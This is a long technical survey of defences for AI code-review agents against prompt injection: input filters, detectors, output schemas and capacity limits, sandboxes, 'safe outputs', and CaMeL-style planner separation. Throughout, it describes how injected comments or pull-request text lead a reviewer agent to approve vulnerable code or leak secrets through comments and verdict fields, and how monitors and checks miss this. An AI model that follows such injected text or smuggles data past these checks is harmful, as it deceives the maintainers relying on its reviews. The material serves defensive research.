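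Comments also record what the author intended, although accurate ones helped only slightly in Thornton's short programs. He tested four automated defences, including comment stripping, in 4,646 further trials. The most effective was cross-checking the code with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. This raised detection to 96.9% and recovered 47% of the vulnerabilities that the models had missed.

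Stripping comments also prevents the reviewer from objecting to false ones. If the project merges the original file, a false comment stays in the code and may mislead the next person or agent who reads it.

### What has to stay in the code

A program that strips comments from code has to parse the file by the rules of its language, because a character that starts a comment in one place may be part of a string in another. It then blanks out the comments in a copy made for the model, ideally keeping the line breaks so that the reviewer's remarks still point to the right lines. If the parser is correct, the program removes every comment. But Python programmers often document functions in docstrings, which the language treats as strings, so a filter that removes only comments leaves them in place.

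Names can also contain a message. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief, the defences suggested by Cloudflare's tests included stripping comments and replacing variable names with neutral ones. In `find_account`, a filter could rename the function `f1` and its argument `v1` without hiding the flaw. It could not rename `execute`, because that name identifies an operation the database library provides. It also could not blank out the string that begins with `SELECT`, because the flaw is that the code joins that string to the visitor's input.

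Test names can also mislead the reviewer. A name such as `test_rejects_unknown_user` describes what the test is supposed to check, which is useful only if the test actually checks it. A filter can replace the name, but the reviewer then has to work out the test's purpose from the code. The filter must leave the program's logic unchanged, because otherwise the reviewer would be reviewing a different program.

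Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, describe a filter that tries to remove only the suspicious parts. It parses the code and picks out comments, strings, names and blocks that seem prominent but have little connection to the main program. It then applies up to three checks to each part. The first uses fixed rules to look for typical injection phrases, invisible characters and similar signs. The second uses a small local model to find sequences of tokens that are statistically unusual. The third replaces the part with something neutral and measures how much the local model's answer changes:

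s(n) = D(π(X), π(X⁽ⁿ⁾))

Here X is the full input, X⁽ⁿ⁾ is the same input with part n neutralised, and π gives the local model's probabilities for the possible answers, such as "vulnerable" and "safe". D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If s(n) exceeds a threshold, the filter removes or replaces part n.

This resembles the test for improper influence, but uses a small model in place of the real reviewer. It has the same difficulty with true comments, which can score as high as false ones.

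The filter's F1 score averaged 0.80 across six families of attack. F1 combines the share of malicious parts that a filter finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 18.3% to 5.8% on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini and from 24.1% to 8.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When attackers designed their text to evade the filter, its detection score fell from 0.82 to between 0.62 and 0.74.

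The filter also altered harmless code. On one set of simple programming tasks, the share of solutions that passed their tests fell by 6.2 percentage points after filtering. On code from larger repositories, an exact-match score fell by 32.7 points, which suggests that the filter changed about a third of the samples in some way. Cheng and colleagues claim that the filter preserves the code's meaning only in rewrites that the software can certify. They also say that the filter does not fully handle triggers spread over many files.

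### Marking text as untrusted

Marking leaves the untrusted text in the prompt but shows the model where it begins and ends. In the simplest version, software deletes any copies of the chosen delimiters from the untrusted text, so that its author cannot fake the end of the marked section. The software then puts the text between real delimiters, and the prompt includes an instruction to treat everything inside them as data. Nakibly and Babo protected their own classifiers this way because the classifiers also had to read text written by attackers.

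*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger form called spotlighting, which marks or encodes the untrusted text so that all of it is recognisable. For example, software might put a special character between all the words, or convert the text to Base64, which represents data with a limited set of letters, digits and symbols. Both methods are awkward for code, because spacing is part of Python's syntax and a model may make mistakes when decoding a long file.

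Correctly written software can guarantee that the marks are in the right place, but whether the model ignores instructions between the marks still depends on its training. Marking also helps little against false claims, because the model is supposed to use the marked text as information.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a related defence, which adds protective instructions to the prompt, on agents that work through a command line. On average, it reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but its effect on the agents' ordinary work varied between models.

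### Screening text with a detector or a paraphraser

A detector is usually a small model that scores each piece of text on how much it resembles an injection. Software compares the score with a threshold and blocks anything above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The software is certain to block only text that scores above the threshold, and an attacker can try to write an injection that scores below it.

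*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors on the kind of text that agents receive from their tools. Liu obtained harmless samples by running the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a model or an attacker. He also used BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The table shows four of the detectors, with detection rates at the threshold where each one falsely flags 1% of harmless samples, and false alarms at its default threshold.

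| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks detected, AgentDojo | Attacks detected, τ-bench | Attacks detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

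A detector's results on one benchmark poorly predicted its results on another. PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because it had been trained on 1,116 examples from that benchmark. The 15 detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and more than 90% of harmless tool outputs. PIGuard, for example, classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with very high confidence. Liu tested only fixed attacks from public benchmarks, so he regards the detection rates as upper limits.

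False alarms add up when a detector screens a pull request in many pieces. If each harmless piece has a probability f of triggering an alarm, and the alarms are independent, the probability of at least one among n pieces is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1% and 50 pieces, this comes to about 39%. In practice, alarms tend to cluster, so the figure would usually be lower, but a rate that seems small for one file can still interrupt many reviews.

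Liu's results on documentation are relevant to code review because repositories contain a lot of it. The detector PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless README passages, and 5.6% after Liu removed the formatting. For another detector, ProtectAI v2, the rate fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. Liu excluded two other detectors because they flagged every README passage.

The attacker's aim also affected detection. Liu asked a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether a text was trying to make an assistant do something the user hadn't requested. On BIPIA, the model caught 69% and 61% of two kinds of attack involving code, but only 1% of attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Injections that change a review verdict belong to this last group. Liu's question was about unrequested actions, and he notes that the model might have caught more with a different question.

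Unlike a detector, a paraphraser rewrites everything. A second model restates the pull request description in its own words for the reviewer to read. If software passes on none of the original text, invisible characters and carefully tuned phrases are unlikely to survive. A false claim that the code is safe may well survive, however, because the paraphraser is meant to preserve meaning. The untrusted text can also mislead the paraphraser. Paraphrasing is unsuitable for the code itself, since a reviewer needs the exact program and a paraphrase might repair a bug or introduce one.

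### Why projects that discuss injection trigger false alarms

Many harmless texts in a repository resemble injections, such as installation guides with commands to run and prompts that set the behavior of AI tools. *CAPTURE* (2025), which tested detectors in several domains, including Python, notes that detectors often rely on keywords and therefore misclassify harmless text. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false alarms on 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly because of instruction-like language such as documentation of system commands. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite detector wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts containing one typical injection word and 10.6% of those containing three. Another detector in the same test flagged none of these prompts.

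Filters that look for injection phrases are especially likely to raise false alarms in security projects, which quote attacks in order to discuss or prevent them. Before settling on their own method, Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. Of the false positives, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match, 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of filters and detectors. The rest included notices against AI, checklists and games. A pull request that improves a project's defences against injection could therefore be among the most likely to be flagged.

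Language models made similar mistakes even though they could take context into account. After Nakibly and Babo removed template text, 1,019 items remained that their second, stronger classifier had labelled "attack". Manual review confirmed only 32 of them and found 11 other attacks that the classifier had labelled as something else.

This problem is worse because attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack per 3.3 million items. At that rate, a detector that caught every attack and flagged just 1% of harmless items would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each real one. Prominent projects attract more attacks, and the census did not count injections in visible text, so there will often be fewer false alarms per attack. But a project that blocks every flagged pull request will probably still turn away far more honest contributors than attackers. Sending them all to a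 human reviewer instead gives up much of the time the AI reviewer was supposed to save.

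## What checks on the model's output can establish

A project can inspect the AI reviewer's answer before acting on it, whatever text the reviewer was given. Ordinary software can establish that the answer has the right form and contains only permitted values, but confirming that the verdict is right would take another review of the code.

### Schemas, length limits and constrained decoding

Suppose the reviewer in the running example has read `find_account`, the function that pastes a name into a database command, and returns this:

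```json
{
  "verdict": "approve",
  "severity": 1,
  "comment": "All names come from a fixed list, so the query is safe."
}
```

The receiving program parses the answer into named fields and compares them with a schema. This project's schema requires exactly three fields. The verdict must be one of three fixed strings, the severity a whole number from 1 to 5, and the comment a string of at most 500 characters. If the answer breaks any of these rules, the program discards it and can ask the model again, stop with an error or record an abstention.

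The program should parse the whole answer, because a keyword search for "approve" would also match "I cannot approve this change". *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault of this kind in Codewhale, a coding agent that runs Python code from a model's reply when the reply contains a certain marker. In one test, the model refused a request but mentioned the marker while explaining why, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as Python.

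Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model is still writing. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software removes all tokens that cannot lead to a valid answer and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ (u in A) p(u)

A is the set of tokens still allowed, p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and p′(t) is the probability after rescaling. In the verdict field, A contains only tokens that continue one of the three verdicts. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* notes that most model providers offer structured output. The project itself should still validate the result, since an answer can be cut off at a length limit.

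Constrained decoding makes the output's format reliable, but it can also suppress a model's warning. Suppose that, without constraints, a model would begin with a warning about a suspicious comment 65% of the time, and would otherwise approve (20%), request changes (10%) or abstain (5%). If the schema leaves no room for a warning before the verdict, decoding rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and the probability of "approve" rises to 0.20/0.35, or 57%. The figures are invented, but the effect follows from the rescaling.

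### Well formed, permitted and true

An answer is well formed if software can parse it into the expected fields. It is permitted if the project's rules allow those values in that situation. It is true if it is correct about the code. For example, a verdict is true if the change deserves it.

A schema can check whether an answer is well formed and whether its values come from a fixed list. Whether a value is allowed can also depend on the pull request, so the program has to look that up. For example, it may need to check that a line number belongs to the diff or that the reviewer may approve changes to a certain file. The table applies all three checks to possible answers about `find_account`.

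| Answer | Well formed? | Permitted? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph saying that the code looks fine | No | Not checked | Not checked |
| Verdict "merge now", severity 1 | Yes | No | Not checked |
| "Approve", severity 1, when names come from a web form | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Approve", severity 1, when names come from a fixed list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows contain the same answer and differ only in the code in other files. A check that examines only the answer therefore cannot accept the correct approval without also accepting the false one.

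In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in their own system, which controls how information flows through an agent. They write that its validator confines "shape and bandwidth rather than semantics", so a misled model can still choose a false value from the permitted set. By default, the system still treats a validated value as untrusted unless a project explicitly decides to trust it.

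Software can check some of the facts behind a verdict. If the reviewer has to quote the line it objects to, a program can compare the quotation with the file to confirm that the line exists, but this doesn't show that the objection is sound. A confidence score, like the one in OpenAI's example schema, adds no independent evidence because the same model produces both the score and the verdict.

### How much information an answer can carry

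Output checks can limit how much an attacker learns from an answer, although they can't establish that the answer is true. If the checks allow N different answers, one answer conveys at most log₂ N bits of information, even if the attacker controls the model completely and can read everything it posts.

Without the comment, the running example allows 3 verdicts × 5 severities = 15 answers, and log₂ 15 is about 3.9 bits. The comment holds far more. With 95 printable characters to choose from in each of 500 positions, its capacity is

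500 × log₂ 95 ≈ 3,285 bits

or about 410 bytes. That is roughly 840 times the capacity of the other two fields together. An access token of 40 characters would fit into the comment 12 times.

The two fixed fields can reveal very little about a long random secret in a single run. If the secret is a 128-bit key, seeing one of 15 possible answers makes an attacker's best guess at most 15 times as likely to be right, which is still a negligible 15 in 2¹²⁸. But the amount that can leak grows with each run, and the answers from 33 reviews could reveal the whole key. A project whose reviewer holds secrets therefore also needs to limit how many reviews an outsider can trigger.

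The calculation has to include everything the attacker can observe. If a rejected answer leaves a visible error on the pull request, the error is a sixteenth outcome and the capacity rises to 4 bits. The program can avoid this by recording every rejected answer as an abstention with a fixed severity. The time a review takes might also convey information, but Kravchenko and colleagues exclude timing channels from their guarantees.

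Numbers need limits too. A confidence score between 0 and 1, stored as a standard 64-bit number, can take about 2⁶² values, so it could carry about 62 bits, many times more than the verdict and severity combined. Rounding it to two decimal places leaves 101 values, or 6.7 bits. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* lets one model send integers and decimals to another without a stated limit on their size, on the grounds that a number can't express an instruction. Kravchenko and colleagues accept only integers within set bounds and decimals of fixed precision. Their rule is safer when the model has access to secrets, because an integer of unlimited size can encode text of any length.

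A project could replace the comment with findings that each consist of a fault category and a line number. Twenty categories and 200 changed lines allow 4,000 possible findings, so each one carries about 12 bits. Software can display a standard explanation for each category, but the maintainers lose the reviewer's own account of the problem, which is often the most useful part of a review.

A project that keeps the comment can scan it for secrets. A secret scanner typically looks for the known formats of access tokens, for strings that seem random, or for exact copies of secrets the project has registered. Exact comparison misses a secret rewritten in another form. Scanning is therefore good at catching accidental leaks and crude attacks, but it leaves the comment's capacity close to 3,285 bits. The reviewer in the running example is better protected because it holds no secrets. Nakibly and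 Babo found that agents in CI workflows often hold them.

### Why the limit protects secrets better than decisions

Shortening the comment or using fewer severity levels makes it harder to leak a secret, which takes many bits. It has no effect on a false "approve", which takes only one bit, as long as "approve" is a permitted value. A reviewer that an attacker has induced to approve everything conveys no information, since its answer never varies, and is useless as a safeguard.

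*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) makes capacity, the amount of information an output can carry, part of an agent's security policy. It ranks a yes-or-no value below a choice from a fixed list, and a choice from a fixed list below free text. A policy may then allow an important action to depend on a yes-or-no value drawn from untrusted data, because that data can influence the action by only one bit. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks and keep new instructions out, but a code review decision can itself be a single yes-or-no value, so untrusted data could still determine the outcome.

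Rules about combinations of values have the same weakness. The project could require every approval to have a severity of 1 or 2, which would reduce the 15 possible answers to 12. This would catch an answer that approves a serious fault, but an attacker who controls the answer can choose a pair that the rule allows.

In some tasks, software can reduce the effect of a lie by combining many answers. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* describes a shopping agent that converts each customer review of a product into two scores from 0 to 10 and then uses the median scores, which a single dishonest customer can do little to change. A pull request usually has one author, though, so several AI reviewers would all read the same person's claims and could make the same mistake.

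Removing "approve" from the list of permitted values prevents a misled model from supplying one of the approvals the project requires, though the model can still miss a flaw. GitHub's default of filing Copilot's reviews as comments has this effect. The drawback is that people have to provide every approval.

### Asking the model and enforcing the rule

Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, measured what happens when a project only asks a model to obey output rules. Their agent writes briefings for investors about Korean companies. The rules forbid it from recommending that investors buy or sell shares and from revealing internal identifiers or processing records. They compared three ways of applying the rules, all with Claude Sonnet 4, and ran 40 scenarios three times under each. Ten of the scenarios were designed to provoke a violation.

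| How the rules applied | Violations that reached the reader | Harmless requests refused | Provoking requests blocked | Runs counted as useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| Separate filter on the output | 0 | 4 | 28 | 88 of 120 |
| Checks in code, with a fallback answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |

With instructions alone, all 30 provoking runs produced a violation. The separate filter stopped every violation, but mostly by refusing to answer. The checks in code kept responses useful because the software replaced any model answer that failed them with one built from approved facts and a template.

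The zero in the last row could carry over to code review for similar rules, such as a ban on certain identifiers. The full score for usefulness probably would not, because no template can review code. When a reviewer's answer fails the checks, the project can only try again, abstain or ask a person. The experiment also concerned violations that software can recognise from the answer's wording, whereas a false "approve" looks the same as a correct one.

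In another test, Ahn and Kim ran the system 270 times in total, using three different models. The model's first answer had the required structure in 234 runs. The rules against recommendations and leaks held in all 270 because code enforced them, but 72 runs failed some other check, such as the one for references to the selected facts. Changing the model therefore affected the quality of the answers but did not weaken the rules enforced in code.

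To find out how widely real programs enforce such rules, Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, call a language model. For each place, one AI agent used a description of the task, but not the code, to work out which constraints the call needed. Another extracted the constraints the code imposed, and human reviewers checked the work in full or by sample.

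Software enforced 78% of all the constraints in the programs. For 67% of the constraints that shape the request to the model, however, the programs only asked the model to comply and never verified that it had. Some of these, such as a request to reason carefully, cannot be checked. But 268 of them concerned form, such as the length of a list or the exact names allowed, and a few lines of code could have tested those.

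Programs that had checks often did not have enough of them. In 82% of places, programs had checks in code both before and after the call to the model, but only 5.3% of places met every constraint that the task needed. The median place met a third of them. Weng and colleagues conclude that programs test the form of a reply more than its meaning. One of their examples of meaning is whether an action was among those the program had offered. That is a question of permission, so ordinary code could close part of the gap. The researchers triggered 38 faults in practice and wrote a patch for each. Every patch stopped the original exploit, but only 23 closed the fault completely. Some of the other faults required a judgement that no fixed pattern could make.

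Several programs approve by default when a check fails or returns an unexpected reply. An optional safety feature in Gemini CLI uses a model to judge tool calls against security rules. It allows a call if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails. STORM, which writes research reports, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lower-case "no" counts as approval. A review program with this fault would approve a change whenever the reviewer crashed. It should approve only after receiving a valid "approve" and treat everything else as an abstention.

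The 5.3% figure makes the systems look more dangerous than they are. Weng and colleagues excluded 83% of the gaps from their security analysis, for example because another check stopped the bad value or because nothing sensitive depended on it. The study also covered many kinds of agents, from coding assistants to financial analysts, and did not examine code review separately.

### Scanning code that a model has written

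If a model's output is itself code, software can check whether it is secure, which comes closer to testing whether the output is right. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested how much this achieves after an attack. They had ten open-weight models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters (small by current standards), each complete 700 partly written Python web programs, each with a comment describing an insecure way to finish the job. Between 77% and 92% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity. The range was 2% to 5% on 700 ordinary coding tasks, partly because those tasks offered fewer opportunities for a security flaw.

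The researchers then ran three analysers on the insecure completions. Bandit, a scanner that searches Python for known dangerous constructs, flagged 21.4% of them. An analyser that follows data from a user's input to a sensitive operation flagged 32.1%, and a small language model acting as a judge flagged 71.0%. At least one of the three flagged 78.4% of the completions, and all three missed the other 21.6%. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed only about 15% (0.786 × 0.679 × 0.290), so they evidently tended to miss the same code.

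These rates depend on an imperfect reference. Munir and colleagues counted code as insecure if a set of five detectors, which included the three analysers, classified it that way. When they left the analyser under test out of the reference, the combined figures changed to 74.5% flagged and 25.5% missed. No human determined which completions were insecure, so flaws that every detector missed do not appear in either figure.

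The experiment also tested code generation, not code review. An AI reviewer outputs a verdict, which a scanner can't check for vulnerabilities. But a project can run the same scanners on the submitted code and compare their findings with the verdict. This kind of cross-check worked best in Thornton's tests. A reassuring comment doesn't change the findings of a scanner that follows fixed rules, but it could mislead the judge that contributed most of the detections in the study by Munir and colleagues. The judge's task was also easier than it would be in a review, because the prompt told the models to remove the comments containing the insecure instructions before returning the code.

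### When another model reads the answer

A project may send the reviewer's comment to a second agent, such as one that repairs the reported faults. If a stranger's text has led the reviewer to include instructions in the comment, they will pass the checks on type and length, because 500 characters is enough for a set of instructions. The second agent will then read them in the same sequence of tokens as its own prompt.

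Kravchenko and colleagues use a rule that makes the danger explicit. When an agent combines information from several sources, the result receives the lowest level of trust among them:

trust(result) = min(trust(source 1), …, trust(source n))

The reviewer's comment draws on the project's trusted rules and a stranger's untrusted code. Under this rule the comment is untrusted, and checking its length doesn't change where its content came from.

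Many agent systems lose track of which text is untrusted. In six of the 40 systems that Weng and colleagues studied, models passed text to one another in chains of up to 12 steps. Across all 40, 48% of model outputs directly affected what the program did next or ran as code, and the share was 54% when influence through such chains was included. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, found the same weakness in tests of several language models, where later stages treated what earlier ones had inferred as authorised without checking it again. He recommends treating any transformed content as untrusted until a separate step has reclassified it.

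Typed outputs can keep free text out of the second model. In the bug-fixing system from *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, the model that reads a stranger's bug report can pass on only a fault category, an estimate of the size of the repair, and a list of code locations. Each location consists of a file number, a role from a fixed list, and the first and last line. Software then converts the file number into a file name. The researchers tested the system on 180 real bug reports with added text meant to make the agent create an unrelated file, and they report that the attack success rate fell to zero.

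This works less well for pull requests. In the bug-fixing system, the stranger writes only the report, and the second model works on a clean copy of the project's own code. In a pull request, the stranger also writes the code and may choose the file names. The typed output protects the second agent only from what the reviewer writes, so untrusted text still reaches the agent if software converts a file number into one of those names or if the agent opens the lines in question.

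Another approach is to let free text through but keep it apart from instructions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design called multi-CaMeL, in which agents exchange trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another, so the data never enters the instructions of the agent that plans the next step. A false statement about the code can still mislead any model that reads the data to judge whether the code is safe.

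## What limits on the agent's actions can guarantee

If software forbids an agent from taking certain actions, it can guarantee that even a completely misled agent won't take them. The agent can still misuse the actions it is allowed, and a review agent needs at least one because it has to report its verdict.

### Least privilege, sandboxes and closed networks

Under the principle of least privilege, a program holds only the permissions its task requires. The reviewer in the running example only needs to read the code, so its token is read-only. GitHub recommends declaring every permission explicitly. It checks the token on its own servers each time the agent makes a request, and the model's output cannot change the result.

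A token limits only what the agent does through GitHub. An agent with a shell can also search the machine it runs on and contact other computers. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that all programs in an ordinary GitHub Actions job share one trust domain, so the agent can reach the passwords, configuration files and logs that the others use. It could then send a stolen password to a website or write it into a public comment.

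GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running AI agents inside GitHub Actions, puts the agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files and connections it can reach. A coding agent needs compilers and many other tools, and reinstalling them inside the sandbox would duplicate work and require access to more network addresses. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the machine's own files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent can run the installed compiler but can't see the contents of the covered folders.

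A firewall lets the agent contact only the domains on a list. The network can't be closed completely if the model runs on a provider's servers, since the agent has to send its prompts there. GitHub handles this with a proxy, a separate program that holds the model's access token and forwards the agent's requests, so the agent never has the token. A gateway holds the credentials for the agent's other tools in the same way.

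GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes an attacker who fully controls the agent's container. GitHub designed the limits to hold even then, as long as the firewall, the gateway, the operating system's kernel and the hardware work correctly. The threat model excludes side channels and covert channels, which carry information through indirect signs such as timing. The limits also depend on the project's settings, because the firewall will pass data to any domain the project allows, including one where an attacker can collect it. Limits of this kind have failed in published cases, so faults in the sandbox remain a risk.

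### One job reads and another writes

A reviewer without write access still needs a way to post its review on the pull request page. GitHub Agentic Workflows use "safe outputs" for this. The agent only requests an operation, and a separate job carries it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, describes the sequence.

The agent calls a tool, for example one that submits a review. A gateway checks the request against a schema and adds it to a file, but has no access to GitHub's interface for making changes. After the agent finishes, a second job collects the file. This job has permission to write to the repository and has no direct contact with the agent. It checks the requests against the schema and counts those of each type against a cap. It then cleans the text, removes links to unlisted domains and confirms that the agent is allowed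 to act on the repository it named. It asks GitHub to make the change only if the request passes every check.

By default, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* limits each run to ten comments on lines of code, one general comment and one new pull request, among other caps. A project can also list the labels the agent may apply. Unless the project's settings allow another target, general comments go to the item that started the workflow, so a misled agent can't post them in a different discussion.

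If the author of `find_account` misleads a reviewer that works this way, the reviewer still can't change the code or open hundreds of issues, because the second job would reject those requests. But it can request an approval if the project allows approvals, and that request would pass every check above. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* includes submitting a pull request review among the available operations, and the second job posts the line comments and the body of the review together at the end. The specification acknowledges the remaining risk that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

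The caps can also block legitimate reviews. Under the specification, the job rejects the whole batch if the agent exceeds the cap for a type of operation, so an injection could suppress a review by leading the agent to request too many comments. This does not get bad code merged as long as the project treats a missing review as an abstention.

Before the second job runs, GitHub has another AI agent check the requested operations for leaked secrets, malicious patches and policy violations. Ordinary software enforces the agent's decision, but the agent can be wrong, as any model can. In a code review there is also little for it to detect, because a false "approve" contains neither a secret nor a patch.

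Separating the jobs does not help if one run can influence the next through shared memory. An agent that reviews a stranger's pull request might save a false note, which the agent reviewing a maintainer's change would later trust. The specification therefore assigns every run one of four trust levels and keeps a separate store for each level. Data can pass only from a higher level to a lower one.

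All this applies only to workflows that write through safe outputs. GitHub also lets authors give workflows direct write permission, which it treats as a separate trust boundary.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A project can check a reviewer's permissions against the rule in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data by injection, so removing any one of them blocks the theft.

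The reviewer in the running example is always exposed to untrusted content, because its job is to read strangers' code. It can also communicate externally, through a comment that anyone can read. Its safety against data theft therefore depends on having no access to private data, which is the case while the project is public and the agent holds no secrets. If someone later gives the agent a password so that it can run more tests, the trifecta is complete, even though nobody has changed the prompt, the model or the form of the answer.

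Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, extends the idea beyond theft. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it can process untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and can't be divided into fresh sessions, the agent needs supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check.

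The AI reviewer in the running example has the first property because it reads strangers' code, and the third because it posts comments and its approval counts towards a merge. Whether it has the second depends on what counts as a sensitive system. If only passwords and private data count, it has two properties and may work unsupervised, even though an attacker could choose its verdict. If the project also counts the power to approve, it has all three and needs supervision. The required human approval provides that supervision only if the human reviewer examines the code. The stricter reading suits code review better because an unsafe merge can do as much harm as a stolen password.

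### Budgets and approvals

Some actions are acceptable once but harmful if the agent repeats them. Projects can limit these with a budget, which caps how often the agent may use a tool. Whether other actions are harmful depends on their details, so projects can require a person's approval before the tool runs. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) tested both limits in a formal model of an agent and proved the results with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

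In one of his examples, the agent may send only one message. It reads an attacker's email before it sends the user's reply, and the instruction injected in that email makes it send a private code to the attacker. The software then blocks the legitimate reply because the agent has reached its limit. The limit controls how many messages the agent sends, but not what they contain. If the agent sends the user's reply before it reads the email, it can't send another message when it encounters the injection. A code reviewer can't use that order, because it has to read the change before it can report on it.

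Approvals differ in how much they cover. If a user called Alice approves only the use of the sending tool, an injected instruction can make the agent send her private data, because her approval doesn't fix the message's contents. If she approves the exact recipient and text, only that message can be sent. The attacker may still learn something from the timing, because an injected call that happens to match the approved text sends it a moment early. Dongol counts exact approval as secure against an observer who sees the contents and order of messages, but not against one who can also time them.

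A maintainer who approved only the tool would let the AI reviewer post any review of the pull request, while approving the exact call would fix the verdict, the comment and the version of the code under review. GitHub applies a similar principle when it dismisses Copilot's approval after new commits. Approving the exact call guarantees that the published review is the one the maintainer saw, but not that its verdict is right.

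Frequent approval requests also take up people's time, and some products now make fewer of them. In 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic was making auto mode, which lets Claude Code work with far fewer permission requests, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Budgets and fixed permissions work without anyone watching, so they suit routine reviews better than repeated approval requests.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

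Another group of designs prevents untrusted text from reaching the model that decides what to do. In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text. Ordinary software passes the quarantined model's answers as variables, so the privileged model can specify where an answer should go without seeing it.

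*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) places this among several designs that share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In its plan-then-execute pattern, for example, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. In another pattern, a separate model instance handles each untrusted document and returns a restricted result.

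A code review with a fixed plan might look like this:

```python
change = read_pull_request()
verdict = quarantined_model(
    question="Is this change safe to merge?",
    text=change,
    allowed=["approve", "request changes", "abstain"],
)
post_review(verdict)
```

Software runs these three steps in order. Text in the pull request can't add a fourth step, send the code elsewhere or apply the verdict to a different change. But it can still make the verdict wrong by leading the quarantined model to return "approve" for a vulnerable version of `find_account`, and the last step will then post that verdict.

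A corrupted answer can also leak information. In Dongol's model of the dual pattern, the attacker decides how the quarantined model answers, and the answer may depend on everything in the query. If the query includes the user's private notes along with the attacker's email, the model can copy the notes into its answer. The plan then sends that answer to the attacker, so taking away the quarantined model's tools does not prevent the leak.

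*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, introduces CaMeL, which adds tags to the dual pattern. The privileged model writes the plan as a program, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these tags before each tool call. It can then block a call that would send the private notes to an outsider, even if the notes are contained in the quarantined model's answer.

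Tags have to track the data used in decisions as well as the data in values. Suppose a plan sends the number 1 if the quarantined model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Both numbers are public, so they pass a check on their tags, but the choice between them can reveal one bit of information about the notes. Dongol proved that this leak is possible in his model of CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, designed to prevent this leak, that tags values according to the conditions that led to them, but Dongol did not analyse that mode.

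FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, labels messages and tool results by trustworthiness and confidentiality. It allows a tool call only if the labels satisfy the project's policy. A strict policy would allow consequential actions only when they depend solely on trusted information. Even a review free of injection breaks this rule because its verdict depends on the untrusted code being reviewed. The project must therefore either stop the reviewer from approving changes or make an exception that also lets through verdicts corrupted by an injection.

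### Judging an agent by its leaks

A useful security test must allow an agent to disclose private information to an outsider when it has good reason to. The traditional test, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depend on private data. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free hours would fail this test even though it did what the user asked.

Dongol's test, relative security, compares the real agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same fixed plan under the same monitor, the software that allows or denies each request. The reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text, while the real agent's model may follow them in any way the attacker chooses. The real agent is relatively secure if an injection causes no leaks beyond those the reference agent already has.

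To define a leak, take two runs, r₁ and r₂, in which the agent holds different secrets. Act(r) is the attacker's input in a run, and Obs(r) is what the attacker observes. The two runs form a leak if

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

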